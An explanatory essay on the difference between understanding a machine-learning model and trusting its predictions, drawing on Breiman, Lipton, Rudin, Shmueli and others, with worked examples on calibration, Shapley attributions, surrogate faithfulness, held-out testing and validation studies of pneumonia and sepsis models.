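# Understanding a model's reasoning or only trusting its predictions: two aims of machine learning and how they change the choice of model

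## Two things one can want from a model

A machine-learning model is a procedure that a computer fits to records of past cases. It takes the facts of a new case and returns a guess about something nobody knows yet. Banks use such models to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to predict how a patient will fare. People who rely on the guesses may want them to be right often enough for the job, or they may want to know how the model gets from the facts to the guess. Many people want both, but the two aims can require different models.

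Suppose a bank is deciding on a loan, and its model predicts an 8% chance of default. If the bank wants only correct predictions, it checks whether about 8 in 100 applicants with that figure default, and whether applicants who default generally had higher figures than those who repay. If so, it prices the loan and doesn't examine the model further. If the bank wants to know how the model reached 8%, it checks which entries in the applicant's file changed the figure and by how much, such as whether two late payments added one percentage point or five.

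Suppose a doctor must decide whether to admit a patient with pneumonia or send them home with antibiotics, and a model predicts a 2% chance of death. If the doctor wants only correct predictions, it is enough that patients with such low predicted risks rarely die. A doctor who wants to know how the model reached that figure will check whether it came from the patient's age and blood pressure or from something that makes no medical sense.

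A predictor is a model that people judge only by how well its outputs match outcomes on the task they use it for. Interpretability is how well a person can understand the way a model gets from input to output.

### Features, labels and held-out data

The facts that go into a model are its features, and the outcome it predicts is the label. In one row of the bank's records, the features might be an income of $42,000, debts of $9,000 and two late payments, and the label might be "defaulted". Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs are close to the labels.

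A model's accuracy on the loans it was trained on is weak evidence that it will predict new ones well, because a model that had only memorised those loans would get them all right and still be useless for a new borrower. An analyst with 10,000 old loans might therefore train the model on 8,000 and hold out the other 2,000 as test data. If the model errs on 5% of the training loans and 15% of the held-out ones, 15% is the better estimate of its error rate on new loans.

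In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman, who spent thirteen years as a consultant before joining Berkeley, describes two projects for the US Environmental Protection Agency. In the first, the agency wanted next-day forecasts of ozone in Los Angeles. His team had seven years of data on more than 450 weather variables, and they trained on the first five years and tested on the last two. The project failed because the final model gave too many false alarms. In the second, the agency wanted to know whether a compound contained chlorine without paying a chemist to study each one. Breiman had 30,000 compounds of known structure, trained on 25,000 of them, and got 95% accuracy both on compounds with chlorine and on those without.

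### Ranking and calibration

Accuracy is a misleading measure when the outcome is rare. If 4 patients in 100 die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is right 96% of the time. Analysts therefore usually check how well a model ranks cases by risk and whether its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs.

AUC measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the chance that the model gives a random positive case (here, a defaulter) a higher predicted risk than a random negative one (someone who repaid). Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two defaulters had predicted risks of 30% and 12%, and three people who repaid had 20%, 8% and 5%. Pairing each defaulter with each repayer makes six pairs. The 30% defaulter ranks above all three repayers and the 12% defaulter ranks above two, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

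A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about ten of every 100 applicants with a predicted risk of 10% default. A model can rank applicants well and still be poorly calibrated. Doubling every predicted risk in the example would not change the order, so the AUC would still be 0.83, but if the original risks were correct, the new ones would be twice as high as they should be.

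*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, using a validation study of 2 million patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly better AUC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and QRISK2-2011 would select 110. Choosing by AUC alone would therefore have led to overtreatment. Yet medical machine-learning studies leave out calibration more often than any other performance measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery.

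Computing either number requires only the predictions and the true outcomes. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) infers from this that people who also ask for an interpretation must want something these scores do not measure.

### Models a person can follow, and black boxes

An inherently interpretable model is simple or structured enough that a person can follow its own computation. For example, a credit scorecard might start at 600 points, subtract 40 for each late payment and add 2 for each year in the same job. An applicant with two late payments and five years in the job gets 600 − 80 + 10 = 530, a sum anyone can check. The scorecard is an additive model, meaning that its score is a sum of separate contributions, each from one or two features.

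A decision tree, which sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, is also easy to follow. In the late 1970s Breiman built one to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts and showed it to the assembled judges. One question in the tree was whether the case came from District N, where delays were longer. As Breiman left, he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

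A black box is a model whose computation people cannot follow. The function may be too complicated for anyone to understand, or its owner may keep it secret (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*).

Breiman's random forest is a black box because it is complicated. It consists of perhaps a hundred trees, each grown with some randomness, and its answer is the class that most of the trees choose. A person can read any one tree but not the combined effect of a hundred. Forests can be much more accurate than single trees. On a letter-recognition task, the error on test data fell from 12.4% for a single tree to 3.4% for a forest, though on a diabetes data set it fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%. Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction.

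Secrecy can also keep people from understanding a model, even a simple one. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the California wildfires of 2018. A model like that might be only three lines long, but outsiders couldn't tell. Disclosure solves this problem, but it doesn't make a random forest any less complex.

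People who use a black box can still ask for a post hoc explanation, an account of its output that a separate method produces afterwards. Breiman once asked a computer scientist at a money management company how he explained his large neural networks to clients. The man said he fitted decision trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed clients the trees, adding, "Keeps them happy!" The clients' satisfaction is not evidence of the trees' faithfulness, which is how closely they match what the networks compute.

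### The question in statistics

Statisticians were debating a related question before machine learning was widely known. Breiman pictured nature as a box that turns inputs into outcomes. An analyst may want to predict future outcomes or to learn how nature connects them to the inputs. He divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the data modelling culture, which he guessed included 98% of statisticians, assume in advance that some equation with random noise generated the data, and draw conclusions from the estimated coefficients. Those in the algorithmic culture, the other 2%, treat the inside of the box as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on test data. Breiman objected that the majority's conclusions are about the equation, and apply to nature only if the equation imitates nature well. He added that few of them tested this by checking the equation's predictions.

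Breiman thought good prediction was also the better way to gain knowledge, and wrote that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." One of his examples was a set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard equation for yes–no outcomes, had an error rate of 17.4%, and measurements 7 and 11 came out as the important ones. Yet a regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. A random forest had an error rate of 12.3%, and measurements 12 and 17 came out as important. Using either of these alone gave an error rate of 14.3%, so the regression, though easier to read, had identified the wrong variables.

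Thirty-two deaths is a small number to draw conclusions from, and other statisticians objected in replies that the journal printed with Breiman's paper. Brad Efron, who had worked on the same data, noted that when analysts repeatedly resampled the patients, measurement 19 came up as important about as often as 12 or 17 did. Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac denied that one had to choose between accuracy and readability, since his company's scorecards had both. D. R. Cox raised a more fundamental objection. He conceded, somewhat reluctantly, that a black box may be best when new cases closely resemble the old ones. But he argued that people often want predictions for changed conditions, such as what would happen to cancer rates if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays, and that such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.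 Breiman agreed, so much of the dispute depends on how often conditions change.

Cox's example is a question about causes. Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, recalled his first impression that Breiman was trying to separate models that describe data from models of the process that generates them, which are causal models. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, made the causal reading explicit by defining explaining as testing a causal hypothesis and predicting as producing outputs for new cases. Explanatory modeling starts from a theory and tests it on existing data. A predictive model needs only associations, and its form can come from the data, but it can use only information available when the prediction is made. For example, the barrel helps explain why a wine turned out well, but it can't help forecast the wine's quality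 while the grapes are still on the vine.

Shmueli also showed that the true model can be the worse predictor. The expected squared error of a prediction splits into three parts:

expected error = noise in the outcome + bias² + variance of the estimate

Bias comes from using the wrong equation, and variance comes from estimating the equation on a limited sample. If two features affect the outcome, leaving one out adds bias but reduces variance, because the analyst has one fewer coefficient to estimate from noisy data. The shorter, false equation predicts better when σ² > β²S, where σ² is the noise variance, β is the true effect of the omitted feature, and S is the variation in that feature, summed over the sample, that the other feature does not account for. If σ² is 100, β is 1 and each case adds about 1 to S, the false equation predicts better with 50 cases, because 100 exceeds 50, and the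 true equation predicts better with 200. Shmueli therefore treats explanatory power and predictive power as separate dimensions, with every model having some of each.

In this literature, "explain" means to explain the world. Someone who asks how a model reached its answer wants an explanation of the model, and Rudin warns against confusing the two. For example, the toy scorecard above shows exactly how a late payment changes the score, but not why people stop paying.

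### Umbrellas and rain dances

People need to know about causes when their decision is meant to change an outcome, but only need a forecast when they are preparing for it. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) imagine one policymaker who faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, and another who sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The first needs to know whether the dance causes rain, while the second needs only a good forecast.

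They put this in a formula. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome (rain) and π the payoff. Then

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (Y) + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct effect of the action on the payoff. It depends on Y, since an umbrella is worth more in the rain, so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X₀, is the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. For umbrellas, the causal part is zero because they do not affect rain. A rain dance could help only by causing rain, so it has no direct effect on the payoff.

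Their real example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US health insurance programme for the elderly. Recovery takes months, so surgery is futile for a patient who will die soon. The team trained a model on 65,395 patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on 32,695 others. About 4.2% of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 24.2% of the tenth whom the model rated riskiest. They estimated that giving those operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk would avert 10,512 futile surgeries a year and redirect $158 million. Using the model this way doesn't require knowing why the patients would die, but it does require causal knowledge from elsewhere that the surgery helps people who live long enough.

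The bank's decision looks mostly like an umbrella problem, and Kleinberg and colleagues list lenders' judgments of creditworthiness among their examples. It looks less like one if the bank raises the interest rate, since a higher rate makes the loan harder to repay. The hospital's decision is a mixture. Admitting a patient is meant to change the outcome, and the death rates in old records already reflect the care those patients received. This is why one pneumonia model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

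### Three positions

Suppose the bank has a model that ranks applicants well and is well calibrated on held-out loans. What would the bank gain by also understanding how the model works?

One reason to want to understand a model is to improve its predictions. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Goals of Interpretability* calls interpretability "not an end in itself, but a means to an end", and lists improving the model among those ends. In a contest to forecast water supply, Molnar found that mountain snow was the most important feature, looked for better snow data, and got better forecasts. Peng (2017), in *When do we need interpretability?*, adds that a film recommender nobody understands is fine until it goes wrong, and then someone has to know what to change. On this view, understanding is not in itself a reason to accept lower accuracy. Lipton points out that if trusting a model only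 means being confident that it will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing.

Another answer is that understanding a model serves purposes other than correct prediction, so people would want its reasons even if it never made a mistake. An applicant may want to contest a refusal, and a regulator may want to see why a medical device works before approving it. An employer must consider ethics and the law as well as productivity, and accuracy scores don't measure whether a decision is ethical or legal.

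Both answers give understanding instrumental value, or worth as a means to something else. The remaining position is that understanding has final value, or worth for its own sake. On this view, a bank or hospital with perfect predictions and no one who needed an explanation would still lack something if it didn't know how its model worked. Researchers can use error rates to test whether understanding improves predictions, and they can check whether an explanation helps an applicant contest a refusal, but the claim of final value has to be judged by philosophical argument.

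## What it is to understand a model's reasoning

Someone who claims to understand a model may understand the world its data describe, the model as a whole, or one particular output. For a credit model, this means understanding why people default, how the model turns any applicant's file into a risk estimate, or how it calculated one applicant's figure. A person can understand any one of these without the other two.

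### The world, the model and the single output

Understanding the world is different from understanding a model or its output. A debt counsellor may know from long experience why her clients stop paying, but not how the bank's model works or why it gave one of them a 9% risk of default.

With the toy scorecard, by contrast, people can know the whole rule without knowing why late payers default. Knowing the rule doesn't always explain a particular score either. An applicant with five years in her job and no late payments expects a score of 600 + 10 = 610. If she gets 570, someone may have entered a late payment in her file by mistake, lowering her score by 40 points, but she would have to see the file to be sure.

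A person may understand only the individual outputs of a large decision tree. A tree twelve yes-or-no questions deep can have 4,096 end points, but each loan applicant's result depends on only twelve answers. A clerk can trace one refusal and know exactly how the tree reached it, yet have little idea how the tree classifies other applicants or why those twelve answers are associated with default.

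Philosophers disagree about whether scientists must understand a model before they can use it to understand the world. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, describe Emily Sullivan's argument that they need not, which uses the example of a neural network that identifies melanoma. (A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which transforms a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the result.) Sullivan argues that scientists' understanding of the disease is limited by uncertainty about how the network relates to it, and that they can reduce this uncertainty while the network remains a black box. Räz and Beisbart have disputed this elsewhere. Even if Sullivan is right, the scientists in her example come to understand melanoma without understanding the network.

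### Three kinds of transparency

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, judges whether someone understands a model by their abilities rather than by their feeling of understanding, which is poor evidence. On this account, a person understands a model to the extent that they can say how changing an input would change the output, or can predict the model's general behaviour without doing the calculation.

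Lipton distinguishes three ways in which a model can be transparent:

- **Simulatability:** a person can work through the whole computation by hand in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and step has a meaning that people can put in plain words, as when one node of a tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

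Linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, can be hard to understand despite their reputation for being easy. Suppose a linear model uses 5,000 engineered features, which an analyst computes from the raw data (for example, the logarithm of a three-month average of a ratio). At five seconds per feature, a person would need about seven hours to work out one prediction by hand, and nobody could keep all the weights in mind. The weights are also hard to put into words because the features are, which leaves only the training procedure transparent.

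Lipton adds that even the weight on a plain feature can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Räz replies that this problem concerns how the model relates to the world. A person may know exactly what the model does with vaccination and still be wrong to infer that vaccines cause flu.

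A short formula that a company keeps secret can be transparent to the company in all three ways but to outsiders in none. The outsiders lack access to the formula, but they can sometimes work it out. If someone knew that the toy scorecard was a weighted sum of late payments and years in the job, they could recover it from the scores of three made-up applications: one with zeros for both (600), one with only a single late payment (560) and one with only a single year in the job (602).

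When developers publish every weight of a deep network, one with many layers, outsiders have complete access to it but still can't follow its computation. If one output takes a billion multiplications, a person doing one per second would need about 32 years. The weights also come without descriptions of what they are for. Beisbart and Räz write that even scientists who know all the parameters cannot easily match the activity of the units to features they recognise in the data, and researchers who reverse-engineer networks are trying to make those matches. Training is only partly understood too. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that the usual training procedures would work on a new problem, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still treats how and why mechanisms form during training as a question for future research. In Lipton's comparison,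 deep networks do have the advantage that they usually work on raw or lightly processed data, which means something to people, whereas linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well.

People also grasp different simple models in different ways. In a linear model, an extra late payment has the same effect on everyone's prediction, so, as Räz notes, a person who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. In a decision tree, a reader can't infer one branch from another and has to start at the top. Räz finds that models become harder to grasp as they take more inputs, grow larger, use more complicated curves for single features, or let features interact in more complex ways. Deep networks are hard to grasp on all four counts. Other models can be simple in some of these ways and complex in others, which makes it hard to give each model a single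 interpretability score. A small tree, for example, can combine several features and still be easy to read.

### How post hoc methods work

People who can't follow a model directly can turn to post hoc explanation. One common kind is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box. To build one for a whole credit model, an analyst runs many collected or generated applications through the black box, trains a small decision tree to predict its outputs (not the actual defaults), and reads the tree. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) point out in *What is Interpretability?* that a tree can in principle imitate a neural network as closely as one likes, but in practice good imitations of useful networks tend to be very large, and pruning them makes them less accurate.

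A local surrogate approximates the black box only near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced one such method, LIME, in 2016. It makes altered copies of one applicant's file, runs them through the black box, and fits a linear model with few features to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. Erasmus and colleagues illustrate what "local" means with a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input. The formula f(x) = x describes this network perfectly for positive inputs, but for an input of −3 it gives −3, while the network outputs 3.

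Feature attribution divides one output among the features. A popular method, SHAP, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S have this applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among other applicants. With n features, the share of feature i is

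φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The last bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The fraction weights these changes so that the result is an average over all the orders in which the features could join.

Suppose a model uses only late payments and debts, and predicts an 8% risk for one applicant when its average prediction is 4%. Fixing only her late payments gives 6%, and fixing only her debts gives 5%. Late payments therefore add two points if they are fixed first (from 4% to 6%) and three if they are fixed after debts (from 5% to 8%), so their share is the average, 2.5 points. Debts add one point if fixed first and two if fixed last, so their share is 1.5. The shares add up to the four points between her prediction and the average. But the two features add only three points separately,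 two from late payments and one from debts. The fourth point comes from having both problems at once, and the shares don't show this because the formula splits that point equally between the two features.

Analysts often use saliency maps to explain how a network classifies an image. They pick a label, calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the network's score for that label, and highlight the pixels with the largest effects. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel can produce a very different map. Rudin objects that a map shows which parts of the image matter but not how the network uses them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially the same, so neither explains why the network would choose one label over the other. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, so readers can't see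 that the maps for other labels may look the same.

### Faithfulness

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere, because nobody would need the black box if a surrogate (a simpler model built to explain it) matched it perfectly. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them.

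Part of this argument is too strong. An explanation can be exactly right over a stated range, as f(x) = x is for positive inputs, and anyone who can run both the surrogate and the model can find where their outputs differ. The more serious problem is that even in the 90% of cases where they agree, the two can give the same output for different reasons.

Rudin illustrates this with models of recidivism, which predict whether someone will be arrested again after leaving jail or prison. Most of these models use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate could imitate such a model fairly well with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black."

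For example, suppose a model predicts arrest for anyone with more than three past offences. In group A, 45 of the 50 people have that many, compared with 5 of the 50 in group B. A surrogate that predicts arrest for everyone in group A and nobody in group B matches the model's prediction in 90 of 100 cases. But its explanation is wrong in all 100, because the model doesn't use group membership.

Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model, with race as one of its inputs, to COMPAS's outputs and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlations with age and criminal history. Outsiders can't check because the formula is secret.

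Shapley shares can mislead in the same way. If the analyst fills in the missing features using only people of the same race, fixing race changes the average prediction, so race gets a share of the output even when the model doesn't use it.

The surrogate in the invented example correctly shows that the model predicts arrest far more often for group A. Someone investigating discrimination would want to know that. Rudin proposes calling such findings "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

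Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match the model's as well. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another calculates 100 × 101 / 2. Both arrive at 5,050, but a description of one program's steps lacks explanatory faithfulness to the other. An explanation of a neural network has explanatory faithfulness if it gives roughly the same numbers at each layer as the network computes there.

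Some philosophers defend explanations that fall short of this. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that it is broadly right to give up completeness, and even realism, for explanations people can understand. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) maintains that imperfect explanations of scientific models can still help people understand natural phenomena. This claim is about understanding the world, so Rudin could also be right that such explanations misdescribe the model. Beisbart and Räz suggest a compromise in which an explanation must be true, but people can gain some understanding from a simplified model if they know where it is wrong. A surrogate with a stated range and error rate might provide that understanding, but the recidivism surrogate would not if its user took race to be the model's reason.

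### Whether "interpretability" has a definite meaning

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that "interpretability" and related words lack precise meanings when people apply them to algorithms. To call a model interpretable is roughly to call it understandable, which leaves open what understanding is and what there is to understand. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, a summary of Krishnan's paper, lists the prediction itself, the inner workings that produced it, and the justification for it. These can come apart. Someone who asks a colleague why she gave an answer doesn't want to hear which of her neurons fired, and tracing an input through a neural network may equally fail to show whether the output was justified. Krishnan concludes that researchers can't tell whether a technical property, such as using few features, amounts to interpretability, because they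 have no adequate account of the concept. (A separate argument of hers is that interpretability is usually only a means to something else.)

Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, shows how much a model's interpretability depends on what we mean by "interpretable". A linear model is interpretable if we mean that it is simple. It may also be interpretable if we mean that it gives verbal reasons, provided someone adds a post hoc method, but not if we mean that it explains what it depends on in the world. Lipton says the answers are nearly the opposite for a human decision-maker.

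Erasmus and colleagues respond by defining interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. A network is interpretable if someone can do this for it. Their definition starts from the claim that neural networks are already explainable by the standards philosophers apply to any scientific phenomenon. Their example is an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. If someone lists the values of the input image, every weight, and the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable class, the grade follows by deduction, even though the list would be enormous. In their view, complexity leaves the network explainable but reduces understanding, which depends partly on the person.

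Beisbart and Räz find the distinction between explainability and interpretability rather stipulative. Computer scientists work hard to make models explainable, which would be odd if every model already were. They also usually want to understand the model itself, rather than simplify an explanation they already have. Beisbart and Räz therefore treat the two as the same thing and analyse them in terms of understanding, which involves several kinds of question. People differ in which questions they care about, but whether someone has properly answered a specific question is a matter of fact.

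Räz accepts that interpretability takes different forms in different models, but denies that this makes it ill-defined. Similarly, mathematicians use different methods to prove different theorems, but they can still check whether a given proof works.

Even after these replies, Krishnan has a good objection to calling a model interpretable without explaining further. The objection is much weaker against a claim such as "a loan officer can work out any applicant's score by hand in a minute", which specifies who understands what and how to test it. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

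### What mechanistic explanations explain

The remark about neurons applies most directly to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained neural networks by finding the internal parts and steps that produce their outputs. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, these explanations show how a network generalises, meaning how it uses regularities in its training data to handle new cases. They say a mechanistic explanation must be falsifiable and must trace the causes from input to output without gaps.

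Much of this work consists of finding representations, which are patterns of activity inside the network that stand for something in the input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions that a pattern must meet to count as representing, for example, an irregular border in pictures of moles. First, researchers must be able to tell from the pattern whether the border is irregular. Second, removing that information must make the network worse at its task. Third, inserting it while the network processes a mole with a smooth border must make the network more likely to treat the border as irregular. A pattern that merely correlates with irregular borders would meet only the first condition, just as race can correlate with a recidivism model's outputs without affecting them.

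Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe limits of mechanistic explanations. How precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose, since guaranteeing safety requires more detail than making a crude adjustment. A mechanistic explanation also covers only one network, while people often combine a network with search tools or other networks, and the combined system may behave in ways that the single network doesn't explain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes that researchers in mechanistic interpretability have no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, want philosophers to help clarify the field's concepts.

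Even a complete mechanistic explanation would leave Krishnan's question about justification open. If a network gave a pneumonia patient a 2% risk of death, the explanation would show which facts about the patient produced that figure and through what steps. A doctor would still need medical knowledge to judge whether those facts were good reasons for the estimate.

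## What it is for a predictor to be reliable, and how that is shown

A bank or hospital that judges a model only by its outputs still has to find out whether they are good enough to act on. A predictor is reliable if it is right often enough for a stated use, over a stated range of cases and conditions. How often is enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Reliability as expected loss

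Suppose 1,000 patients with pneumonia come to a hospital and 100 of them need a bed. Using model A, the hospital would send home 10 of those 100 and admit 90 people who could safely have gone home. Using model B, it would send home 30 and needlessly admit 30. B makes 60 mistakes to A's 100, so it is more accurate (94% against 90%). But if we count a needless admission as one unit of harm and sending home someone who needs a bed as 50, A's mistakes do 10 × 50 + 90 = 590 units of harm and B's do 30 × 50 + 30 = 1,530. If sending home someone who needs a bed counted as only two units, B would be better, with 90 units of harm to A's 110.

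To write this as a formula, let x be the facts of a case, y the true outcome, f(x) the model's output, a(f(x)) the action people take on seeing that output, and L the cost of that action given the outcome. The expected loss in a population P is

R_P(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P [ L(a(f(x)), y) ]

which is the average cost per case over cases drawn at random from P. A model is reliable for a use if this figure stays below a limit that its users set, in every population they intend to use it on. With the 50-to-1 costs, A loses 0.59 units per patient and B loses 1.53, so a hospital with a limit of 0.8 could rely on A but not on B.

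If every mistake counts as 1, the formula gives the ordinary error rate. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, likewise define accuracy relative to the distribution that the cases come from, so a claim about a model's accuracy must specify which cases it covers. They also describe work by Freiesleben and Grote, who call a model robust if its performance stays fairly stable under specified changes in conditions. How much accuracy it may lose and still count as robust depends on how serious errors are in the field where it is used.

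The expected loss covers patients who haven't arrived yet, so people can only estimate it. They usually start with a held-out test, and can go on to a test at another site, a prospective study (which follows the model on new patients as they arrive), a randomised trial, and monitoring for as long as the model is in use.

### Held-out tests and rare groups

In the earlier loan example, the analyst found an error rate of 15% on 2,000 held-out loans. If those loans are a random sample of the population the bank will lend to, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off the estimate is likely to be:

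P(|test error − true error| > δ) ≤ 2e^(−2Nδ²)

With N = 2,000 loans and δ = 0.03, the right-hand side is 2e^(−3.6), or about 0.055. The error rate measured on a test of this size therefore has at most a 5.5% chance of differing from the true error rate by more than three percentage points, however complicated the model is.

This guarantee fails if the analyst also used the test loans to choose the model. If someone tries 50 models on the same 2,000 loans and reports the best score, that score is partly luck, which is why Grote and colleagues say that an analyst can use a test set only once. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, points out that this rule is hard to follow because, strictly, researchers shouldn't test a new design on data used in a paper they had already read, since the paper may have influenced the design.

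A model that is accurate on average can also work badly for a particular group. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 4,352 patients, and 0.5% of them, about 22 people, have a rare condition. The model gets all 22 right. If its true error rate for such patients is p, the chance of 22 correct answers is (1 − p)²². That chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/22), or about 0.127, so even after a perfect score the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 13%. To lower the bound to 1%, the hospital would need to test 299 such patients with no mistakes. If 0.5% of patients have the condition, that requires a test set of about 60,000.

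If the model were wrong about all 22 patients, its accuracy on the whole test set would fall by only half a percentage point, so overall accuracy would barely reveal the problem. A hospital that wants to know how the model does on this group has to find more of these patients and report their results separately.

### An X-ray network at another hospital

Even a very large held-out test only covers cases like those in the training data. When another hospital uses the model, the new cases may differ from the ones its developers built and tested it on, which is called a distribution shift.

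In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems to test how well a neural network detects pneumonia at hospitals it was not trained on. They trained the network on images from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from these two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University's hospital network.

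The likely cause is that pneumonia was much more common at one of the training hospitals, with 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images labelled as showing it and 1.2% of NIH's. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs used to compute the joint AUC, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without came from NIH. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked everyone from Mount Sinai above everyone from NIH therefore had an AUC of 0.861. That rule can't distinguish between patients at the same hospital, where the network's AUC was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) or 0.733 (NIH).

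To test whether X-rays reveal where they were taken, Zech and colleagues trained another network only to identify the hospital. It did so correctly for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough for this on their own.

They then tested whether a pneumonia network would use this information. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only each hospital's share of the cases. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH had 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on held-out images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Of the five splits, this one had the highest AUC on held-out images and the lowest in Indiana,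 so anyone choosing by the held-out test would have picked the worst network for Indiana.

The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 images showed pneumonia. The 95% interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained on just one of the two hospitals did not do significantly worse on the Indiana images than on images from their own hospital. But the experiment with the split is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a clue, since nothing else about the training groups was meant to differ.

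The problem remains even if a model is used in only one hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency-department X-rays from its ward X-rays without error. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A good result at a second hospital also would not show how well the model would do at a third.

### The Epic sepsis model

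In sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these. The model raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The alerts were correct for 843 hospitalisations, or 12% of those flagged. In 660 of these, the patient received antibiotics in time anyway, so an alert might have led to faster treatment in only 183.

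Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, gave two reasons for the gap in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). Epic identified sepsis partly from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and it dated the onset of sepsis to when clinicians intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and left out scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Andrew Wong, the lead author, told MedCity News (2021) that the model was "essentially trained to identify which patients will be billed for sepsis".

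Singh thought Epic had used a different definition, not made an error in its analysis. But hospitals want such a model to find sepsis that doctors haven't noticed yet, so the Michigan figure is more informative for that use.

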